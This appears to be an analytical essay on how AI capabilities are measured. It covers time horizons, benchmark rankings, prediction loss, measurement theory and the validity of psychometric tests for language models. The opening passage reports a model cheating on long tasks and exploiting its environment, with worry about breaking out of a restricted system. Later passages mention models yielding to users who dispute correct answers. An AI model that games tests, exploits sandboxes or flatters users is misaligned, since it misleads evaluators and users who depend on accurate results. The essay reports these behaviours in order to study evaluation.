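A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above 16 hours. If the evaluator leaves out the four attempts in which the model cheated, it has solved three out of six and the horizon is about 16 hours.

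METR used the same runs in all three calculations, so the estimates differ because of how it counted cheating. More runs would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't show which method is right, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone who plans to leave the model alone with a long programming job should count cheating as failure, while someone who worries that the model could break out of a restricted computer system should count the exploits as evidence of skill. Counting them as failures could also underestimate the model's programming ability, because it may have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

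Under METR's standard rule, the result is 11.3 hours, and a defender of the engineering view could cite that figure. But the rule depends on what the task writers meant to allow. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, and it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. METR relied on other benchmark scores, shared by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

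### Ranking models instead of scoring them

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, defends benchmarks without claiming that individual scores mean much. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts many of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and give a distorted picture of what models can do, but argues that they still drove progress in machine learning because they ranked models reliably. Researchers could train a model however they liked on one part of the data, and everyone compared results on the other part. A developer can use such a ranking to choose the better of two designs without knowing what an accuracy of 80% means.

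The best evidence comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using new images from the original sources and following the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10. The scores should have stayed about the same if the original ones had measured a stable level of ability.

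The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet, an influential early model, was 64th on both versions of ImageNet. The model that had been first came third, and the one that had been fourth came first, but these two had been less than half a percentage point apart. On ImageNet, a simple equation describes the relation between the two scores:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

A model that scores 80% on the original ImageNet test should score about 68.6% on the new one, and a model that scores 70% should score about 57.5%, so the gap between them grows from 10 points to about 11. Developers had spent almost ten years adjusting their models to the old test sets. If they had been fitting their models to those particular images, later models should have lost more of their advantage on new ones, but they kept it. Recht and colleagues think scores fell because the new images were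 a little harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, scores almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet test.

Developers had trained all of these models for the same task on the same data, but companies train language models on different and mostly secret collections of text. Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have prepared much more than others, so a weaker student may get the better mark.

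*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared how 24 benchmarks ranked 61 language models. For each pair of benchmarks, it measured agreement using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. The average was 0.51, which means that, if there are no ties, two benchmarks put about three out of four pairs of models in the same order. Even benchmarks of the same kind often disagreed. Tau was 0.56 for the two mathematics benchmarks.

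They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.74, which means about 87% of model pairs were in the same order, and in mathematics it rose to 0.82. This supports Hardt's explanation, though all the models were fairly small, with at most about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The method also requires suitable training data and permission to train the model, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data and also brings the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks closer together.

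Ranking models after equal preparation shows which does best once trained for the task, but a customer may want to know which does best as sold. A ranking without the extra training could be more useful to that customer, provided the benchmark closely resembles the customer's own work.

Rankings that combine many tasks can also be unstable. Hardt compares such a ranking to an election in which each task's ordering of the models is a ballot. Adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the best ones, even though the best models' answers stay the same. Small changes to a single task can also alter a ranking. Cherep, Singh and Maes cite an experiment in which two supposedly equivalent versions of a task ranked standard learning algorithms differently. Even a stable ranking can measure the wrong thing, because the procedure doesn't check why the better models scored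 higher.

### Prediction loss and training compute

Some measures of a language model are purely computational and need no human labels or definition of reasoning. For example, a model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss depends on the probability it assigned to the piece that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits. The total loss over a text is roughly the size of the file the model could compress it to. Researchers divide this total by the number of characters or bytes to compare models that split text into different pieces.

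Low loss often goes with high benchmark scores. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) found that models' average scores on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematical reasoning rose almost in a straight line as the models got better at compressing text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern across models that differed in size and in how they used their training data. The models all followed a single curve relating loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks.

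The 2024 study showed that loss predicts the average benchmark score, which it used as a stand-in for intelligence because the concept was too abstract to measure otherwise. It did not show that loss measures intelligence directly. Measuring loss more precisely doesn't help to establish whether the average reflects intelligence, which is the question the engineering argument was meant to avoid.

Loss also predicts some kinds of performance better than others. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies widely during training, especially for small models, while averages over tasks are steadier. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports experiments that varied weight decay, a training setting, before the models were trained further on reasoning tasks. Models with similar loss before the extra training sometimes performed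 differently after it, and in some cases the model with the lower loss performed worse. For language models in chemistry, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) found that larger models and more data reduced loss without consistently improving results on particular tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that loss can seem more useful in some studies than in others partly because models differ in their training. When they ranked 61 models by loss, a measure of how well each predicts text, the ranking's average agreement with benchmark rankings was only 0.47. It rose to 0.73 after the models received equal extra training. Loss is therefore probably a good guide for a developer comparing similar models during training, but a poorer one for a buyer comparing finished products from different companies.

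Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is easier still to interpret. A developer can double it, and everyone can agree on what has doubled. But it measures what went into the model. If two models are trained with the same amount of compute on very different data, one may be much better at French or chemistry. Neither compute nor loss by itself measures whether a model's output demeans people.

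### Scales and formal definitions

Metrology is the study of how physical scientists make measurements comparable, for example by using common units and calibrating instruments against a standard. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes combining metrology with mathematical theories of measurement and applying the result to AI. He wants evaluators to state what they are measuring, what numbers they assign to it and which calculations with those numbers make sense.

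Whether it makes sense to say that one model has twice as much of something as another depends on the type of scale. Energy use has a true zero, so one model can use twice as much energy as another. A leaderboard ranking shows only which model did better, and the difference between first and second may be much smaller than the difference between second and third. Someone who says that a model scoring 80% is twice as capable as one scoring 40% is assuming that the score measures capability from a true zero, without having shown that this is justified.

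A single scale for capability may not even exist. Suppose evaluators want to give each model a number, f, such that f(A) is at least as large as f(B) exactly when A is at least as capable as B. This works only if the comparisons are consistent. If A is more capable than B, and B is more capable than C, then A has to be more capable than C. Suppose three models come out as follows on three subjects:

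| Place | Coding | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

If "more capable" means better in most subjects, A is more capable than B, B is more capable than C, and C is more capable than A. Giving each system a single number can't represent this cycle. The evaluators could average each system's three scores instead, but then they would have to decide how much law should count compared with coding. The mathematics is useful for identifying this choice, but the evaluators need other reasons to decide it.

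Perrier describes an AI system as a stack of layers and proposes different methods for different layers. Chips are at the bottom, and engineers can measure their voltage and energy use with calibrated instruments. The supporting software, the model and its behaviour sit above them. The top layer consists of properties such as cooperation between systems and alignment with human values, and he says that measuring these most closely resembles psychometrics. His proposal therefore supports engineering methods for only part of the system. It is also only an outline, which he has not yet tested on a real evaluation.

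Perrier argues that a term such as "understanding" must become a measurable function before anyone can use it to compare systems, and that what matters is a procedure that people can repeat. But two laboratories could write down different repeatable procedures for "understanding" and get opposite results. To decide between them, they would have to discuss what they mean by the word, a step that Perrier leaves out and that Wallach and colleagues would want to add.

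In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the first of the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knew, how much experience it had and how different the tasks were from that experience. If two programs play a new game equally well, but one needed a hundred practice games and the other ten million, the first showed more intelligence. Chollet states the definition mathematically, measuring information by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The definition applies to a machine without assuming that the machine has anything like a mind.

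Chollet's definition of intelligence is probably the most ambitious attempt to define a psychological term for machines, and it answers the complaint that high scores may only reflect practice. But it relies on the length of the shortest program, which no general method can compute, so any test has to use something simpler. Someone also has to choose the range of tasks and decide what knowledge to take for granted. Chollet bases both choices on people, and assumes basic human knowledge of things such as objects and counting, which he takes from developmental psychology. Someone who thinks intelligence is partly a matter of having a lot of knowledge could reject the definition without making any mathematical error. In the social scientists' terms, the definition is a systematized concept, and it is more explicit than those most evaluators provide.

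### What an evaluator can claim without a construct

An evaluator can still say that a particular model, run with particular software, passed the tests for 80.3% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. This is true whatever anyone thinks programming skill is, and even though some of the tests are bad. But the model might not pass the same share of new tasks, just as the image classifiers didn't keep their accuracy on new images.

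Rankings carry over better, but an evaluator has to state the conditions. The models need the same training data or equal preparation, and the evaluator should test them all on the same task with the same software. A company comparing two versions of its own model can often come close to this, because it knows what went into each and can repeat the test. People who run a public leaderboard of models from different companies usually can't, so a small lead may only mean that the leading model's training data contained more problems like those in the test.

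## The case for borrowing the method but not the human tests

An evaluator who wants to claim more than a pass rate or a ranking needs a construct. In a position paper they revised in May 2026, Sühr and colleagues argue against getting one by giving a model a test that psychologists or educators built for people, though this is the quickest way. They compare using such a test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

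Sühr and colleagues call it an "ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait when nobody has checked that the test works the same way on models. Their comparison with a robot arm, which plainly has no pulse, makes this sound more certain than it is, because they admit that they can't prove language models have no personality. Their argument is about the burden of proof, which they place on anyone who wants to read the score as a sign of the trait.

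People who make this case don't object to every use of human tests. They think comparing models with people on the same questions can be informative, and a model's mark of 90% on a law exam does measure how well it answered those questions. But a law graduate with the same mark can probably also tell a real court case from an invented one, and the model's mark doesn't show that it can.

### How psychologists build a personality test

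Sühr and colleagues use the Big Five Inventory-2, a questionnaire with 60 items, to explain what goes into a psychological test. Its developers intended it for English-speaking adults. Building such a test takes five steps:

1. Psychologists propose a construct. They look at how people differ in behaviour and preferences and suggest a few traits that could summarise the differences. The Big Five are open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.
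2. They write items that should go with each trait, such as "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" for open-mindedness. Some items are reverse-keyed, which means that agreeing with them indicates less of the trait.
3. They collect answers from a sample of the people the test is for.
4. They use factor analysis to estimate how strongly each item goes with each trait, and rewrite or drop the items that don't work. Because this selection can exploit chance patterns in one sample, they check the result on answers they didn't use for choosing.
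5. They use the scores to predict how other people in the same group will behave.

A model takes the test after all this work is finished. The loadings describe how answers and traits go together among English-speaking adults, not language models. Sühr and colleagues call this population mismatch. It can also occur among people. The SAT, an American university admissions test, would produce marks for six-year-olds, but they wouldn't mean the same thing as marks for teenagers.

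Construct mismatch arises before anyone writes an item. The Big Five summarise differences between people, who have bodies and grow up among other people. If models differ from each other in other ways, these five traits may summarise those differences poorly. Researchers might fix a population mismatch by re-estimating the loadings on models and replacing the bad items, but better items won't fix a construct mismatch, because the trait they are supposed to measure may not exist in models.

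### Measurement invariance

Psychologists face a milder version of the population problem whenever they translate a questionnaire or give it to a new age group. They check for measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues define as follows:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

X and ξ are again the item score and the true level of the trait, and g is the test-taker's group. F gives the probability of scoring at or below each possible value. The equation means that once a psychologist knows how extraverted people are, also knowing their group doesn't change which answers to expect from them.

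In the earlier example, the item "I am talkative" had an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.8, so a person with an extraversion of 1 had an expected answer of 3.8. Suppose models have extraversion too, but their loading is only 0.2, perhaps because training has led nearly all of them to describe themselves the same way. A model with an extraversion of 1 then has an expected answer of 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.2. A researcher who applies the human equation to this answer will calculate an extraversion of (3.2 − 3) / 0.8 = 0.25, a quarter of the true value.

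Different intercepts can hide the problem. If the intercept for models were 3.6, the model's expected answer would be 3.8, the same as the person's, and the test would seem to work. But if both had an extraversion of 0, the model's expected answer would be 3.6 and the person's would be 3.

Metric invariance is a weaker form of invariance in which the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ. A one-unit difference in extraversion then changes the expected answer by the same amount in both groups, so researchers can compare differences within each group but not the groups' averages.

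To check for invariance, researchers estimate the equation separately for each group and test whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. In an example from Sühr and colleagues, the item about finding clever ways to do things loaded on open-mindedness at 0.60 in a human sample and at 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. Researchers disagree, however, about whether repeated runs of one model count as a population.

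If a test fails this check, researchers still don't know why. The items may be bad, the trait may work differently in models, or models may not have it. A pass would also be inconclusive, since a model could have learned from human writing which answers usually go together. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* that the definition also applies only to groups that have the trait. Anyone who tests whether a personality questionnaire is invariant between people and models has therefore assumed, at least provisionally, that models have personalities.

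Invariance can also fail between two models. The knowledge test MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal questions can raise a model's average score considerably, but Sühr and colleagues think it would be absurd to say that this raises its general intelligence. For comparisons between people and AI systems, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that researchers look for individual items that are harder for one group than for the other even when both have the same ability.

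### Predictions that a false theory would fail

Sühr and colleagues describe a simplified version of a common kind of study, in which researchers give a model a Big Five test, find no significant difference between its average scores and those of people, and conclude that the model has a human-like personality.

A model could produce this result even if its answers didn't depend on the questions. Suppose a scale has ten items, five of them reverse-keyed, and the model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 every time. Researchers subtract the answer to each reverse-keyed item from 6, so five of the 4s become 2s. The average is (5 × 4 + 5 × 2) / 10 = 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model's score looks like an ordinary person's. Answering 1 every time, or 5 every time, would also give an average of 3, because the two halves of the scale cancel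 out.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models. Five of the models chose the same answer for every item.

The study's main weakness is that almost no result could have counted against its conclusion. If the model's averages had been unusual, the researchers could have said it had an unusual personality. Sühr and colleagues refer to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted researchers to have their theories "subjected to grave danger", meaning that they should make predictions that would probably turn out wrong if the theory were false. A prediction that would have come true either way offers the theory very little support.

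Image recognition research had a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a neural network's decision. The maps looked plausible, and people took this as evidence that they explained the decisions. Other researchers then found that networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced similar-looking maps.

For the personality test, a slightly riskier prediction is that an extraverted model will agree with "I am talkative" and disagree with "I am quiet". The model that always answers 4 fails, because once its answers to the reversed items are flipped, it averages 4 on one half of the scale and 2 on the other. Predictions about behaviour outside the questionnaire are riskier still. Researchers who believe models differ in agreeableness could predict that the highest-scoring models will give in most often when a user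 disputes a correct answer. If those models gave in no more often than the others, the researchers would have reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures agreeableness.

### Why the first position is easily misread

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI evaluators should learn from the social sciences, but they expected that some readers might take this to mean giving a chatbot an IQ test. In their paper's impact statement, they write, "We do not suggest naïvely transferring measurement instruments designed for humans". They add that their view is similar to that of Wang and colleagues, who warn that "tests developed for humans may not be reliable or valid for AI systems".

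Wang and colleagues give two reasons against giving human tests to AI systems. First, changes that people would barely notice, such as reversing the order of the questions, can considerably change a language model's answers. Second, the signs of a trait may differ between people and models. Psychologists treat quick thinking as one indicator of intelligence in people, but small language models usually run faster than large ones without being more intelligent.

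People probably still misread Wallach and colleagues as recommending human tests for AI models because those tests are much better known than the procedure behind them. The word "psychometrics" adds to the confusion because people use it for both. Researchers who gave models human tests also described their work in the language of psychology, so the recommendation is easy to mistake for more of the same.

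Wallach and colleagues would let evaluators adapt an existing instrument if they can show that it is valid enough for the new purpose. This leaves more room for existing instruments than the title of Sühr and colleagues' paper suggests. But Sühr and colleagues would presumably accept a human test that had passed the same checks, so in practice the two groups disagree mainly about where evaluators should start.

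They also differ over what validity means. Sühr and colleagues adopt a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. This definition suits extraversion better than demeaning text, because demeaning text consists of linguistic patterns rather than causing them.

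### Human language in AI research

Human tests may also appeal to researchers because researchers often describe AI systems as if they were people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, tried to measure how common this is. They collected 158,847 abstracts of computer-science papers from 2023 and 2024 that mentioned a system, network or model. In each relevant sentence, they hid the word for the system and used a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit in its place. They counted a sentence as anthropomorphic if "he" or "she" was more probable than "it", and an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence.

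The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Ibrahim and Cheng also examined an older collection of papers on language processing, where the share rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

These figures show how researchers write, not necessarily how they think. The high-scoring sentences often used verbs such as "answers" and "explains", which are hard to avoid when describing a chatbot. Some of the increase may therefore reflect more writing about language models.

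Ibrahim and Cheng are more concerned about the assumptions behind the language. They list five:

- Human-like ways of doing things, such as reasoning in words, are the best ones for models.
- A model has to reason explicitly about human values to be safe and helpful.
- Evaluators should measure a model's capabilities in human-like ways.
- When a model's behaviour resembles a person's, people should judge it as they would judge the person, for example by attributing an intention to deceive.
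- Conversations between people and models work like conversations between people.

The assumption about evaluation can lead researchers to miss weaknesses that people don't have. Ibrahim and Cheng cite McCoy and colleagues' finding that language models are sensitive to how probable a task or example is, which McCoy's group attributes to the models' training in predicting text. According to Sühr and colleagues, the same group found that models do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text. People who write exams for humans have no reason to vary how common the answer's text is, so their exams probably wouldn't reveal this weakness.

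Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to notice when they are assuming that models resemble people, and to try alternatives as well. They don't want researchers to stop comparing the two, and they acknowledge that the comparison has led to advances such as prompting a model to work through a problem step by step. Their paper supports caution about human tests, but it doesn't show that any particular test fails.

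### Claims about harm

Sühr and colleagues argue that reading human traits into test scores also causes practical harms, including misplaced trust. They point to the media attention after researchers reported that GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, the licensing exam for American lawyers. They then mention three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI.

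The lawyers evidently trusted the system too much, but Sühr and colleagues don't show that the exam result contributed to that trust. The lawyers may never have heard of the result. They may have been short of time, or the citations may have looked real.

There is better evidence that people generalise badly from what they have seen a model do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people using what a model got right or wrong to judge where else it would succeed. People's judgements followed consistent patterns but didn't match the models' strengths. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. According to *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Vafa and colleagues also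 found that people are good at using a person's performance on one task to predict how they will do on another, but poor at doing this for language models.

In the experiments for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. Someone who thinks this way would conclude from a good exam result that a model is also good at legal research. Exam results could therefore plausibly lead to misplaced trust, though these experiments dealt with performance on particular tasks, not news about exams.

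The evidence that human-like language itself increases trust is mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in which 954 people read descriptions of fictitious AI products, some written to make the products sound human and others to avoid this. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products that sounded human, although the type of product made a difference. Human-like design may have a stronger effect. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites one experiment in which human-like features increased people's trust in a self-driving vehicle, and another in which anthropomorphism was among the strongest predictors of trust in robots.

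Sühr and colleagues also claim that humanising AI systems could help companies avoid liability by shifting the blame to their models. Their example is a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot made by Character.AI. The company argued that the chatbot's outputs were protected speech under the US First Amendment. This is weak support for the claim, because books are also protected speech and people don't attribute personalities to them. The harm is still conjecture, since Sühr and colleagues say only that stories about human-like traits "might" help companies avoid liability, and they don't cite a case in which a court accepted such an argument.

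### Tests built for AI

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to find out how models' behaviour varies, define constructs that capture the variation, and develop and validate tests for them as psychologists do for people. Some of these constructs might be meaningless for people, just as anxiety might turn out to be meaningless for models. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet similarly recommended designing new tests for AI while keeping principles of psychometrics such as standardisation.

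Wang and colleagues divide the work into three stages and illustrate them with a medical assistant. In the first stage, researchers identify constructs that could explain how well the system performs. They can ask experts, who might suggest communication skills and clinical reasoning, or look for patterns in performance data. In the second stage, they write test items that depend on communication skills and not on unrelated abilities such as spatial reasoning. In the third, they check whether the results are stable and predict outcomes such as user satisfaction.

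Researchers can still take ideas from human psychology at the first stage, but they may have to change the definitions. For example, emotional intelligence in people includes being aware of one's own emotions. Wang and colleagues would drop this part for AI systems and keep the ability to recognise, understand and respond to people's emotions.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), who work at a company called Evolutionairy AI, suggest some constructs of this kind in *Machine Psychometrics*. They propose giving each system a profile that covers, among other things, its calibration (whether its confidence matches its accuracy) and its resistance to suggestion. An evaluator could measure resistance to suggestion by having users insist on wrong answers and counting how often the system gives in. This test doesn't require a questionnaire or any assumption about what the system feels.

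Naming a construct doesn't show that it exists. A system that readily accepts suggestions on history questions might resist them on medical ones. If so, "resistance to suggestion" would label several unrelated habits, and a single score for it would be misleading. Evaluators would have to rule this out before using the score to predict how the system will behave on a new subject.

That kind of validation can take a long time. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, which psychologists began to suggest was distinct from short-term memory in the 1970s. It took decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but different. Developers release new language models every few months, and a test calibrated on one generation may not work on the next. Sühr and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with what population a model belongs to. One advantage of testing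 models is that researchers can repeat a test as often as they like.

Another objection is that new constructs lack the meaning that made people care about the old ones. A hospital manager who hears that a system is good at reasoning has some idea of what to expect from it. If researchers find a new construct in their data and call it "factor 3", a high score will mean nothing to her, even if it predicts the system's performance very well. If they call it "reasoning" instead, she will expect the system to have the other abilities that go with reasoning in people. Freiesleben thinks evaluators should start from human theories partly because this keeps the technical meaning of a term close to its ordinary one.

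Sühr and colleagues partly agree. They imagine a benchmark whose creators claim that it measures general intelligence because its scores correlate with scores on other supposed intelligence benchmarks. All these scores might reflect only how much compute was used to train the models. The creators could define "machine intelligence" as training compute, but this would mislead people who know the word "intelligence" from its use for humans. Sühr and colleagues therefore require that a test of any trait with a clear human counterpart correlate strongly with indicators of the human trait, so evaluators who want to keep using words such as "intelligence" would still need theories about people.

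People can do without human terms such as "reasoning" when the consequences of a behaviour are obvious. A hospital manager doesn't need a theory of human personality to care how often a system abandons a correct diagnosis because a doctor disagrees with it. But she does rely on the human meaning of "reasoning" if she wants to know whether the system can handle cases unlike any it has been tested on. A new construct could replace that word only if it had a record of predicting how systems perform on unfamiliar cases.

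## The case for starting from human theories and tests

Someone who calls a colleague a sharp reasoner expects her to handle math problems and complicated legal cases, and probably to have broad knowledge and a good memory. People such as the hospital manager will expect the same of a model that "reasons", however an evaluator defines the word. Freiesleben concludes that evaluators should start with psychologists' theory of human reasoning, test whether it holds for models, and change it where it doesn't.

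He mainly wants to borrow the theory, because it makes predictions that evaluators can check. He doesn't claim that models reason as people do, and he doesn't want evaluators to use established intelligence tests unchanged. Whether a test is valid depends partly on who takes it, and a model may have read the questions and answers during training.

### Three accounts of construct validity

Researchers disagree about what it takes to show that a test measures a construct. Freiesleben compares three accounts from psychology and education.

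Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest of these frameworks in 1955. In their view, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the web of expected relations among constructs and observations. Reasoning, for example, is whatever helps people with logic puzzles, tends to go with a good working memory and has little to do with emotional intelligence. A test measures reasoning if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

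Samuel Messick in 1989, and later Michael Kane, asked whether the conclusions people draw from a score are justified. If a company uses a reasoning test to choose a model for filling in tax forms, it needs evidence that models with higher scores fill in forms better. Messick also considered the ethical consequences of using the score.

Sühr and colleagues adopt Denny Borsboom's strict 2004 account of validity. Under this account, a reasoning test isn't valid for a model unless something in the model corresponds to reasoning and causes its scores, however well those scores fit a network of theoretical relations.

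Freiesleben rejects Borsboom's account for models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behave in certain ways. Researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. A defender of Borsboom could answer that people should then stop describing models as reasoning. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because such words help people describe and predict what models do. But evaluators still need to find out whether the word "reasoning" helps people predict a model's behaviour. If it leads people to expect abilities that the model lacks, they would be better off without it.

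Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify a conclusion but say little about what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically require a network. This is a good reason to build one, but not to ignore the other questions. Freiesleben would add those later, when attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of scores. Arguably they should be added now, since developers and governments already use evaluations to make decisions.

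Borsboom's main reply to Cronbach and Meehl is that a network can give a word a meaning without showing that the word refers to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists related phlogiston to burning, rusting and breathing, but there was no such substance. He also doubts that psychologists' networks are detailed enough to pick out a single construct. Freiesleben answers that these networks lack detail because it is hard to give the same people many tests, whereas an evaluator can easily give many to one model.

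More tests would help distinguish reasoning from similar constructs, but they wouldn't show that reasoning exists. Scores could rise together only because some models had more training compute. Freiesleben accepts that correlations don't establish a cause, but argues that a cause should produce correlations, so finding none would count against the construct. If there is no cause, scores that fit the network still give people some justification for using the word "reasoning". That may be enough for the hospital manager, as long as the correlations also hold for new models and new tasks.

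### Reasoning in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Freiesleben takes his network from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many ability tests vary together. The theory puts a general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and processing speed below it, and narrow abilities such as continuing a sequence at the bottom. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones. Psychologists still debate whether *g* is real, but most accept that it describes the pattern of people's scores.

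An evaluator who follows Freiesleben's method first writes tests for the narrow abilities. For sequence continuation, she might ask for the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. She would score 21 as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1. Models have almost certainly seen this sequence, the Fibonacci numbers, in training, so she also needs unfamiliar ones. She needs other kinds of sequences too, such as days of the week, so that the test represents the whole task.

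She then compares her results with those of another sequence benchmark. If the two don't correlate strongly, at least one of them is probably a bad test of sequence continuation. She does the same for logic puzzles and planning, then takes a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score.

Next she checks the network's predictions. In people, reasoning goes with working memory but should be independent of emotional intelligence. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model have these scores (invented for illustration):

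| Model | Reasoning | Working memory | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Large | 70 | 60 | 80 |

Reasoning rises with working memory, as predicted, but it also rises with emotional intelligence. If the same thing happened with many models, it would count against applying the human theory to them, but it could also mean that the emotional intelligence test was really measuring reasoning. A failed prediction shows that the theory or the test is wrong but not which one, a difficulty philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem.

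Freiesleben would often suspect the benchmark first, because AI benchmark design is still immature. The faults in SWE-bench give this view some support. But an evaluator who keeps repairing her benchmarks until the correlations match the human ones will never find out if the human theory is wrong. Meehl, who helped invent nomological networks, also wanted researchers to expose their theories to a serious risk of refutation. The evaluator could do so by stating in advance what result would make her give up the theory, such as two well-made tests of working memory both failing to correlate with reasoning across a wide range of models.

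A single model with uneven scores would be weaker evidence, because the theory is about correlations across many test-takers, and these allow for exceptions. Freiesleben nevertheless counts very high reasoning and very low working memory in one model as a conflict with the theory.

Changing the network to fit models also has a drawback because, as Freiesleben says, it changes what "reasoning" means. If reasoning in models turned out to be unrelated to memory, the evaluator could put this in her definition, but the hospital manager would probably still expect the two to go together. The more evaluators revise the human theory, the less it helps them keep the ordinary meaning of "reasoning".

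### Using the hierarchy to define AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, used CHC theory on a larger scale. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose ten broad abilities, left out physical ones such as motor skills, and adapted tasks from psychologists' tests for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

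| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Each ability's score is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. Reasoning has ten points: four for induction, two each for deduction and theory of mind (working out what others believe), and one each for planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback). GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adaptation. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still had scores only for these two models, so the totals are a poor guide to current systems.

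The profile can reveal weaknesses that other benchmarks hide. For example, a developer can make up for a model's inability to store new memories by giving it a very long text to work from. The model may then do well on a task that fits into that text and badly on one that takes weeks. Another advantage is that psychologists drew up the list of abilities for other purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that a system therefore can't pass by doing well only on a favourable selection.

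The same paper distinguishes the theory from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, how to weight them and when to declare that a system has passed. The evidence for CHC theory doesn't settle those decisions. GPT-5's total would be 52% (57 out of 110) if long-term memory storage counted double, and 60% (54 out of 90) if speed didn't count. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also takes its categories from CHC theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight, so a system with no body and perfect marks for everything else would score 0.5 out of 1. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses a similar scheme.

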